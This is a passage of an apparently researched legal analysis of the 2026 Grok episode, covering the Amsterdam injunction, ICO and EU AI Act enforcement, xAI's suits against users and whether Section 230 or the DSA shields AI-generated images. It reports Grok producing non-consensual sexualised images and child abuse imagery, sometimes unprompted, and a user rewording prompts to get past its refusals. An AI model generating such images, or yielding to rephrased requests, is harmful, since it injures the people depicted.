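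xAI argued that users make the images and use Grok only as a tool. The judge replied that the argument did not prevent an injunction, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images". The judge left open whether xAI was itself liable for the images. The ruling therefore supports the practical half of the developer view, that xAI must stop the images at the source, without deciding whether xAI owes victims compensation. Jahangir compared the ruling with the EU Court of Justice's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025, which made platform operators jointly responsible under the GDPR for users' posts containing sensitive data. The Amsterdam judge did not cite it, and described xAI as an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes companies that carry other people's content.

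The judge could apply the GDPR to sexualised pictures of identifiable people because those pictures use their personal data. For CSAM, which can depict invented children who have no personal data, the judge relied on a general Dutch rule against conduct that is improper under unwritten law.

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their express consent, and from producing or distributing CSAM in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks these bans, although for X Corp., the American company, this restriction applies only to the undressing ban. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to a maximum of €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) claims that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in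 a photo lives. There is no public sign that anyone has appealed or that Offlimits has collected any penalty.

### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The ICO is examining many of the same questions under British law. It contacted X and xAI in early January and opened formal investigations into xAI and X's Irish company on 3 February. The investigations cover whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok's design and deployment.

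The ICO can demand information, order a company to change its practices, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It said at the outset that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach, and that it would not comment while it investigated. It does not appear to have announced an outcome in the ten months since.

The ICO's powers suit the developer view in one important respect, because investigators can question xAI about the model itself without having to show that X handled a particular post badly. That makes the ICO one of the few British authorities that could examine the standalone app's private output under a law already in force when the episode began.

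### Britain's two new offences

British lawmakers have also created two criminal offences, one mainly for users and one for toolmakers. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create or request a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). Parliament added this offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as section 66E, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A separate offence covers images of children.

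This law reflects the first step of the argument for developer responsibility, because the crime is complete when someone makes or requests the image, whether or not anyone shares it. But it mostly targets the person who types the prompt. Asato invokes section 66E in her claim, even though users made the January images before it was in force. The section may help her show how seriously Parliament regards the conduct, but it could not make those earlier acts criminal.

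Under Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. Companies and their officers can commit the offence, which extends to conduct abroad and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Slaughter and May gave 29 June 2026 as the date it would come into force.

How far the offence applies to Grok depends largely on the words "for use as". They clearly cover an app that a developer sells for undressing people, but they apply much less clearly to a general chatbot that can also do this. xAI would presumably argue that it supplies Grok for other purposes. A prosecutor could point to the features xAI built for adult content, but the case would still be harder than one against a dedicated nudification app.

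### The EU ban

The EU wrote its ban to cover general tools as well. In November 2025, before the Grok episode, the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. EU lawmakers agreed in March 2026 to add a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes, partly because of Grok, and reached a deal on the whole package in May. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

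Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the two new points in Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Both prohibit "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems:

- **Point (ba)** applies to systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The exception is where the person has given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation".
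- **Point (bb)** applies to systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, which it defines by reference to an EU directive from 2011.

The consent must be for the generated image itself, so a woman who posts a holiday photo has not consented to images generated from it. The rest of point (ba) is narrower than it first appears. Most of the published estimates of Grok's output included people in bikinis or underwear, and a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini may not show "intimate parts". X's restrictions of 14 January, which mentioned bikinis, went further than that reading of the ban. A developer could also use the word "realistic" to argue, as xAI is arguing against Asato, that nobody would mistake the picture for a real one.

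The ban covers three groups, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The first is companies that put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content. The second, which matters more for Grok, is companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The third is deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so the ban probably doesn't cover the stranger on X. It could apply to X as a deployer, because X offers Grok to its users.

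The law does not set a precise test for safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate technical measures. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For at least the first weeks, developers must comply without knowing how the Commission will finally interpret the rule.

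The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act together on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Breaking the ban carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 6% of turnover under the DSA. The ban is too new to have produced a decision against anyone.

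### Can a ban work for a general tool?

Bans are easiest to justify for apps that only undress people in pictures, because these have almost no legitimate use and society loses little by prohibiting them. Grok also answers questions and edits ordinary photos, and the ability to change someone's clothes in a picture is useful to a clothing shop. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through the European Parliament, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, a description that fits single-purpose apps better than Grok.

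Consent makes the problem harder because a generator cannot determine from a photo whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. An adult may lawfully request a revealing picture of herself, and her request looks the same as one from a stranger using her photo. A developer that takes the ban seriously will therefore either verify identity and consent or refuse such edits for everyone. Refusing is far cheaper, but it blocks some lawful images.

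This objection is a good reason to reject a rule that shuts down any tool capable of making a harmful image. It is a weaker argument against a duty to take reasonable precautions, because a developer can restrict one function and leave the others alone, roughly as X did in January. Losing some consensual bikini edits also seems a small sacrifice for protecting people who never agreed to appear in such pictures. The loss would be greater if developers responded by blocking medical images or art, but the Commission's final guidelines could reduce that risk by describing what a developer does not have to block.

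It is harder to say how much failure the law should tolerate, since no filter stops every prompt. Under a reasonable-measures test, Grok's developer could comply with the EU ban even if Grok sometimes produced a prohibited image. The Amsterdam order is stricter because it prohibits the output itself. The judge reasoned that the companies would owe nothing if they had made the images impossible to generate, "as they themselves claim". That was a fair response to their categorical denials, but as a general rule it would be harsh on a developer that had been candid about the limits of its filters.

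### New bans or enforcement of existing law

The Amsterdam case is one of the better arguments for enforcing existing law in answer to Vergnolle's question of whether to do that or write new rules. The judge used the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, and a general rule of Dutch civil law. The order came five weeks after Offlimits applied for it and more than eight months before the EU ban took effect. Asato and the ICO are also relying on law that existed before the episode.

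But other attempts to use existing law have been much slower. Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir. The ICO, like the Commission, has yet to announce a result from a case it opened last winter, and Asato filed her claim about five months after the images appeared. Getting a quick injunction also takes an organisation with the money and expertise to bring a case, and most victims have no such organisation to support them.

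The EU ban adds a rule against creating the image, so an authority does not have to argue from general data protection principles. It also covers AI-made CSAM in which no real child's data appears, and it applies to Grok's standalone app, where the DSA probably does not. But it will not make an understaffed or reluctant regulator act faster, and companies can challenge new bans in court. xAI is contesting Minnesota's ban on AI-made fake nudes on constitutional grounds, although a federal judge has left the ban in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

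In January 2026, enforcing existing law was probably more urgent than the ban, because much of Grok's output already appeared to be illegal. The ban should matter more for the next generator, because its developer will know before launch that the law requires safeguards.

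## The view that users are responsible and regulators overreach

xAI's argument in the Asato case that it "did not determine" what users typed is part of a broader position. On this view, the person who asks for an abusive image should answer for it, and laws aimed at the company behind the tool mostly restrict people who have done nothing wrong. X, xAI and Musk all defend some version of this. So do civil-liberties advocates who have no stake in Grok, and their version is stronger.

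### The case for holding users responsible

Most of what an image generator can do is lawful. A generator cannot determine whether the person in a photo has agreed to an edit, but the user usually knows. Criminal liability normally depends on what people knew and intended, and by that test the user is the obvious defendant.

Prosecutors can often already charge users who generate illegal images. Britain has made it a crime to create or request a non-consensual intimate image. Police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

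The other half of the argument is that a law punishing the company, unlike one punishing abusive users, can limit what everyone is able to make. If a company risks a large fine for each illegal image it misses but faces no penalty for refusing lawful ones, it will refuse anything doubtful. It could block nude art, a crude cartoon of a politician, or an adult's picture of herself. Few of the people affected would complain to a regulator, so the losses would be hard to see.

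American law already treats users and platforms differently in a way that suits this view. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that either the states or the federal government could regulate people who create and spread deepfakes, but only the federal government could regulate platforms because of Section 230, the main American law shielding platforms from liability for what users post. But Rozenshtein was discussing political deepfakes that users post, not pictures that a platform's own generator makes.

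### What X, xAI and Musk have said

On 4 January 2026, X's safety account announced that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. Musk posted an almost identical warning. He also said the British government "wants any excuse for censorship", as Mediaweek's *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI* reported.

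Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* describes a fuller version of this argument, which Musk gave on 14 January. He argued that Grok acts only on users' prompts and refuses illegal requests, but that "adversarial hacking" of the prompts sometimes produces something unexpected, and the company then fixes the bug.

The company still held this view in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued it and its affiliates over Grok's images. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, it said that people who tried to make such material had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It called for prosecutors to pursue them "to the fullest extent of the law". It also said that it now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards.

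The rule about uploads is a reasonable warning to users, but it is an incomplete account of who is responsible. Someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, whereas Grok has to make the image before someone who prompts it can get one.

Hacking and circumvention also explain few of the January images, which users typically got by asking in plain words. Users who warn Grok that the subjects have not consented are not trying to fool a filter. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images after such warnings, even with X's new restrictions in place, according to Claims Journal.

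### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Wayne Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. Harwood, 67, is from South Carolina, where police had arrested him and three other men earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, described the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. Microsoft had sued a group in 2024 for making harmful images with its AI service, but it accused them of stealing access keys and hacking the generator. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* found no evidence that Harwood had hacked anything.

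xAI alleges that Harwood used Grok to turn ordinary photos of adults and children into sexually explicit images without their knowledge. He allegedly opened several accounts under false identities and, when Grok refused a request, kept rewording it to get past the filters. The complaint describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

xAI's legal theory is a contractual one. Harwood accepted its terms of service, which forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children, and xAI says that he broke them. It claims that this exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It wants a declaration that Harwood broke the terms, unspecified damages and a permanent ban.

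xAI also relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses. If Harwood's alleged victims sue xAI, it wants Harwood to pay. When xAI filed the case, none of them appeared to have done so.

Even a complete win would not establish that only users are responsible. An indemnity matters only if xAI has something to pay, and a contract between xAI and Harwood cannot take away his victims' right to sue xAI. The indemnity would let xAI try to recover the money from him afterwards, but one man in his late sixties is unlikely to cover a large award.

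The clause is also hard to reconcile with the companies' defence of free expression. It covers claims "in any way related to" a person's use of the service or the resulting images, even if the user broke no rule. Read literally, it would make a satirist pay xAI's legal costs if a politician sued over a lawful cartoon. That could discourage lawful speech about as much as the regulations Musk complains about.

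Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable. He still objected to this suit, because xAI wants one man to bear the cost while leaving out of its complaint that "we built and promoted the machine". A reader replied that indemnity follows from Masnick's position, since if only the user should be liable, the user should also pay. The reader has a point about consistency, because Masnick's objection makes most sense if the company shares some of the blame, as people who favour a developer duty believe.

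No ruling in the case has been publicly reported, and Claims Journal mentioned only the filing when it described the suit on 20 November. Another reader of the Techdirt article, Corey Quinn, suspected that xAI hopes Harwood will not respond. xAI could then win by default, without anyone contesting whether a consumer contract can shift such costs to an individual.

xAI has also used its terms against a woman who says she is a victim. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over Grok's images of her. xAI sued her in Texas for breaking a term about where users may bring claims. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Curley (2026), in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*, but xAI was still pressing the case in August, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported. The contract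 that xAI presents as a way to hold abusers to account can therefore also burden the people they abuse, if those people have accounts.

### Free expression without the commercial interest

Digital-rights groups have raised free-expression objections mainly to rules that require platforms to remove images quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image. It argued that platforms would rarely have time to verify reports, would rely on crude automated filters, and would take down lawful material, including journalism. It also warned that the law did too little to deter false reports.

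The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, welcomed the Act's criminal penalties but warned that its removal rule would be easy to misuse. The group's warning is better evidence than anything xAI has offered, because the group sells no image generator and has good reason to want abusive pictures removed.

These warnings apply less directly to safeguards inside a generator. A wrongful removal takes down something a person has already published, perhaps a news photograph, while a user who is wrongly refused can still make the picture with other software. But a generator's filter acts on every request, and users whose prompts it blocks may have no way to appeal.

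Minnesota has the clearest dispute over a law of this second kind. On 7 May 2026 the state enacted a ban on AI nudification tools, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to The Next Web (2026), xAI claimed that the law could cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimsuits, and that a service could owe $50 billion if its users made 100,000 banned images.

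A single banned image could cost $500,000, as much as X earns from 62,500 monthly subscriptions at $8 each. With penalties that large, it would be rational for a company to switch off a feature rather than trust a filter. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, according to MPR News (2026). It had an obvious interest in predicting drastic consequences, but the penalties do give companies a reason to withdraw features.

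xAI's reading of the law is more doubtful. The Next Web called it "contestable" and pointed out that the law exempts tools that require technical skill from the user, which presumably protects ordinary photo editors. The statute's definition also depends on whether a person would believe that the "intimate part" in the picture belongs to the individual shown. That wording seems to leave room for an obvious cartoon, and it is hard to see how it would cover an ordinary picture of a man without a shirt.

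Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his observation that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Frank also doubted that xAI faced irreparable harm, because it had waited almost three months to sue. In a court filing, the Attorney General's Office had argued that xAI's main alleged injury was financial.

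On 9 September, Frank again refused to freeze the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). A federal appeals court then paused the law (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). The pause is a success for xAI, but it does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

A free-speech argument can be sound even when the company making it has a commercial motive, since newspapers also defend their rights partly to stay in business. But xAI's own terms forbid users to create images that undress real people, so it can hardly claim that those images are expression worth protecting. Its better argument is that punishing offenders afterwards barely affects lawful users, while heavily fining a company for every unlawful image it misses leads it to block images in advance, including some lawful ones.

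Musk's remark about censorship does not make that distinction. Jamie Hurworth, a British lawyer quoted in IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), called it "deeply misplaced" to defend non-consensual sexual images as free speech. That is a good answer to anyone who defends the abusive images themselves. It does not answer the worry about lawful pictures that a cautious company would block along with them, and legislators can address that worry by defining the banned images narrowly and keeping penalties in proportion. (The companies' objection to foreign regulators is a separate one, about national borders.)

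### Whether prosecution can do the job

In its suit against Harwood, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. At least 244 arrests had followed, or about one for every 300 reports. Prosecution can probably achieve more than this ratio suggests, since investigations take months and one person can be the subject of many reports. But all these reports concern children, so they don't help an adult whose photo a stranger has altered.

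Police also depend on xAI to identify users, particularly those who use false names, as xAI says Harwood did. Oregon alleges in its complaint that xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports since 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information. If that is right, prosecutors cannot reach more users partly because xAI has not provided enough information.

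In a class action against xAI, one plaintiff says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo taken when she was 11. According to her complaint, xAI reported the case but attached only the original, innocent photo, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address data that would have helped identify him. No court has tested these claims, but xAI cannot blame the user for how it handled the report and the police request.

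xAI also played a part before any user committed a crime, because it designed the tool and chose to offer a "spicy" mode, which Oregon describes as part of an effort to stand out from competitors. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing plaintiffs in the class action, alleges that xAI responded to the January outcry by limiting image generation to paying subscribers and advertising the mode as a premium benefit. The limit had a legitimate purpose, since payment details can help police trace an abuser, but it also gave xAI a financial interest in the feature that had caused the outcry.

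Oregon's case avoids much of the argument over who made the images. The state is suing under a consumer protection law, alleging that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks. A company can mislead its customers about a product even if every harmful use of it is a crime committed by someone else, so the user's guilt would be no defence to that claim.

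## Whether the image counts as the company's own content

Oregon can sue over what the companies told their customers without proving who made any particular picture. People who sue over the pictures themselves usually have to address who made them, because an online service's standard defence is intermediary immunity, which covers only content from someone else.

The limit follows from the purpose of the rule. A newspaper picks and edits the letters it prints, so it can be liable if one is libellous, while a bookseller who has not read a libellous book usually is not. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy like a newspaper because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have faced less legal risk than one that moderated. The US Congress responded a year later with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A host cannot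 read everything its users post, and if it were liable for each post as its author is, it would delete a lot of lawful material or stop hosting.

That reasoning is much weaker when the host's own corporate group makes the picture. In the holiday-photo example, the woman supplied the photo and the stranger gave the instruction, but xAI's model drew the body and the Grok account posted the result. Nobody had to search millions of users' posts to learn what Grok was producing.

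### The words "in whole or in part"

Section 230 bars courts from treating a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A defendant has to show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. X and xAI can probably show the first, so the argument over Grok concerns the other two. (Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would not stop a federal prosecution over CSAM.)

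The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One picture can therefore have several providers, and a company that helped create it is still a provider even if a user helped too. Read literally, the definition seems to include xAI. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case about YouTube's recommendations, though neither his remarks nor theirs bind a court.

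X could argue that it only hosts Grok's posts and that they come from "another" provider, xAI, which is a separate legal entity. xAI can't make that argument. A court might reply that X helped to develop the pictures by building the feature into its service. No reported decision settles this. The question doesn't arise in the class action that a South Carolina woman filed in January 2026, because she sued only xAI companies.

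### How much help is too much

"In part" cannot cover every kind of help, because then a company that supplies a text box would be responsible for whatever people type into it. The leading test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required them to choose answers about their sex, sexual orientation and children from set menus, and used the answers to decide which listings they saw. Two fair housing groups called this unlawful discrimination.

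In the Roommates.com case, the court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so through its required questions and its filtering, so it had no immunity for them. It kept its immunity for an open comments box where users could write whatever they liked. The site still avoided liability, because the same court ruled four years later that housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate.

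One of the court's examples resembles the holiday photo. If a user writes that a named person did not steal an artwork, and the site deletes the word "not", the site has turned an innocent message into a libel and cannot claim immunity for it. Similarly, Grok starts with a lawful picture of a clothed woman and makes the change that turns it into an abusive one.

xAI's best reply is that the stranger, unlike the user in the court's example, asked for the change. The Ninth Circuit protects "neutral tools" that people happen to misuse, and xAI used nearly the same phrase for Grok when it sued Terry Harwood. It could also cite a 2016 decision in which the court held that Yelp did not create content by combining users' ratings into an average number of stars. On this argument, Grok is a more elaborate way of processing what users supply.

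But Yelp's average rating contained only what its users had put in. The stranger supplied a sentence, and the woman's photo did not show the body that Grok drew. If X had displayed only the stranger's words, the woman would have received a nasty reply but no picture. The comparison with Yelp is weaker still when Grok adds sexual content that nobody requested. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in the South Carolina woman's case, in August 2025 a reporter asked Grok for pictures of Taylor Swift, without asking it to remove her clothes, and received topless videos. Jess Asato makes a similar allegation in London.

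Under the material-contribution test, xAI therefore probably has no immunity for the bikini picture. The result is less certain for a harmless-looking image that becomes unlawful only when the user adds a caption, because the unlawful part would then come from the user.

### Claims about the product's design

A plaintiff can also argue that the case is not about publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered a lawsuit over a crash that killed three young men in Wisconsin. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and many users believed that Snapchat rewarded speeds above 100 miles an hour. Parents of two of the victims argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The court let them sue because their claim treated Snap as the maker of an unsafe product, which Snap could have made safer without altering anyone's messages.

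The January class action uses this theory against Grok. It alleges four design defects:

- xAI had no safeguard to ensure that people consented to sexualised pictures of themselves.
- Its process caused Grok to make such pictures.
- Its process also caused Grok to publish them.
- Grok could not delete its own posts when the person shown asked it to.

These defects do not all fit *Lemmon* equally well. Posting the result publicly is a design choice, and a court could find it dangerous without deciding who created the picture. The claim about the missing delete function is closer to a complaint about moderation, which Section 230 normally covers. Unlike Snap's filter, the first two defects can be fixed only by changing what Grok produces. If a court saw the pictures as users' content, xAI could argue that claims based on those two defects target content rather than design. If it saw them as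 xAI's content, that argument would fail, but the plaintiffs would hardly need the design theory to escape immunity.

Platforms already make this objection. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit let victims sue X over a reporting system that allegedly made CSAM too hard to report, but barred most of their other claims. Google and TikTok then argued in a different case that the ruling did not create a general exception for reporting tools, according to MLex's *Google, TikTok say X Corp. decision supports dismissing US product-liability case* (2025). Meta, which lost a post-trial motion in a case about addictive design, said such theories "improperly circumvent Section 230", in a statement quoted by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Meta expects to win on appeal, so higher courts may still narrow claims based on product design.

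So far, courts have been fairly receptive to claims against AI companies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), another law firm's survey, describes several cases that went ahead under ordinary product, negligence or defamation law, often without the court discussing Section 230. A Florida federal court let claims proceed over a chatbot's alleged harm to a minor. A Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT, and OpenAI won, partly because it had warned users about errors. So xAI could lose the immunity argument and still win a case. The main question also remains open, because courts that did not discuss Section 230 did not decide whether it applies.

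### How the lawsuits against xAI deal with immunity

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, according to her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, defective manufacture and negligence among her claims. In case a court still treats the dispute as one about publishing, she also argues that what Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reported. She is contesting two different conditions for Section 230 immunity, and only one of her arguments needs to succeed.

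The South Carolina woman's case followed eight days later in San José, California. She had posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and the next day found Grok's picture of her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove the picture, and it stayed up for three days. More than a hundred people viewed it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work. In *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, Hendrix (2026) counted eleven legal claims. Most concern xAI's conduct as a manufacturer or a business, but one is for defamation, which by definition treats xAI as a publisher. That claim can survive only if the picture counts at least partly as xAI's own, so it would test the authorship question more directly than the design claims.

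The case now has four plaintiffs. Three, including a man who had posted a shirtless photo, are X users who say the Grok account posted altered pictures of them. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse*. In her case, xAI hosted no public post, and her complaint is about making the images.

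Three Tennessee teenagers filed another proposed class action in March. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (Miller, 2026) identified the case as a possible test of the statute. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the teenagers, says the abuse also involved outside apps that licensed xAI's technology. An amended complaint added Stability AI, which releases image models for anyone to download, and alleges that third parties built nudification apps on its models. Such a developer is even less like a host than xAI is, because it may never store the user's photo or the result. But it is also further from the abuse, and the plaintiffs will have to show that its design choices caused the harm.

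A proposed class action filed on 26 August 2026 challenges how xAI trained Grok. The lead plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, was abused as a small child, and images of the abuse have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM, including images of her, and that Grok then generated new images of her. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that she wants a court to order xAI to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated. She also alleges that xAI fed Grok's abusive outputs back into training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

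The training allegation largely avoids Section 230 because choosing to train on the original images would be xAI's own act, even if other people uploaded them, and would not involve publishing anything. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs also accuse xAI of publishing Grok's results directly to X, which would raise the authorship question again. The plaintiffs rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation claim $150,000 each without proving the amount of their loss. With thousands of class members, the total would run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

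The public evidence for the training claim is thin so far. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train deepfake capabilities* describes two main supports. The first is that Grok's terms allow xAI to train on anything posted to X, so CSAM posted there was probably included. The terms gave xAI the opportunity, but it could have filtered such material out. The second is that the known digital fingerprints of Doe's images have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. A newly generated image would not normally share an exact fingerprint with an old one, although some kinds of hash matching recognise altered copies. Even a true match could come from a user who gave Grok an old image to edit, which would not require training on it. Access to xAI's training records could settle the matter.

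Virginia and Oregon both sued on 23 November over the companies' safety claims. Oregon also makes a claim closer to *Lemmon*, that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $2,500 in Virginia, though neither state has yet proved any violation.

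No reported ruling in these cases decides whether Section 230 covers Grok's pictures. The courts have dealt with preliminary disputes instead:

- In San José, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported.
- A California judge also refused to pause that class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
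- In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be St. Clair's case, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

Where a case is heard could affect the result. *Roommates.com* and *Lemmon* bind federal trial courts in California but not in Texas, so St. Clair may have to persuade a judge to adopt reasoning that the San José court must follow.

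Musk's companies have also used Section 230 selectively when challenging state laws. X relied on it against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes, and won. Judge John Mendez reasoned that platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. That reasoning would be hard to apply to pictures that Grok made. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a Minnesota judge rejected X's Section 230 argument against that state's election deepfake law. For xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech as a legal theory. xAI's lawyers may doubt that Section 230 immunity covers a generator, or they may only have wanted to avoid an early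 ruling on the point.

### The European exemption for hosts

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a host less than Section 230 does. It applies to information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, and stored at a user's request. The host is protected if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or if it acts quickly to remove the content once it knows. A host that ignores a victim's well-founded complaint can therefore lose its protection in the EU, though it would generally keep its immunity in the United States.

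The wording distinguishes requesting a picture from providing it. The stranger on X requested the picture and its public posting but did not provide the picture. Recital 18 of the DSA makes the same distinction, because under it the liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself.

The EU Court of Justice also requires a host to play a neutral role, a test it developed in cases about Google's advertising service and eBay. A host is neutral if it processes users' material in a merely technical and automatic way, but not if it takes an active part that gives it knowledge or control of the material. eBay, for example, could lose its protection by helping a seller improve or promote an offer.

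xAI could point out that Grok is automatic too, and that no employee sees a picture before it appears. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that automatically indexing and recommending videos does not by itself give a platform knowledge of illegal ones. But YouTube was organising videos that users had made. Automation may show that xAI did not know about a particular picture, but it does not make the picture the user's.

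In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim Grok posted on X about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court considered that xAI had adopted the claim as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. The case involved text, and an interim order from a regional court has limited weight, but the same reasoning would apply to an image that Grok posts in a public reply. It would apply less easily to an image that a user generated privately and posted from their own account.

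X could again say that it only hosts posts by xAI, a separate company. Article 6 withholds protection when the user acts under the host's authority or control. That exception fits this case poorly, because xAI, the user, owned and controlled X, the host, during the episode. A court might disregard the separation between the companies, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on such a case or decided whether Article 6 covers AI-generated images at all.

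Even a protected host can face an injunction, because Article 6 lets courts order a service to end or prevent an infringement. Victims who want the pictures stopped may therefore not need to establish first who authored them. The liability exemption matters more when they seek damages.

### *Russmedia* and data protection

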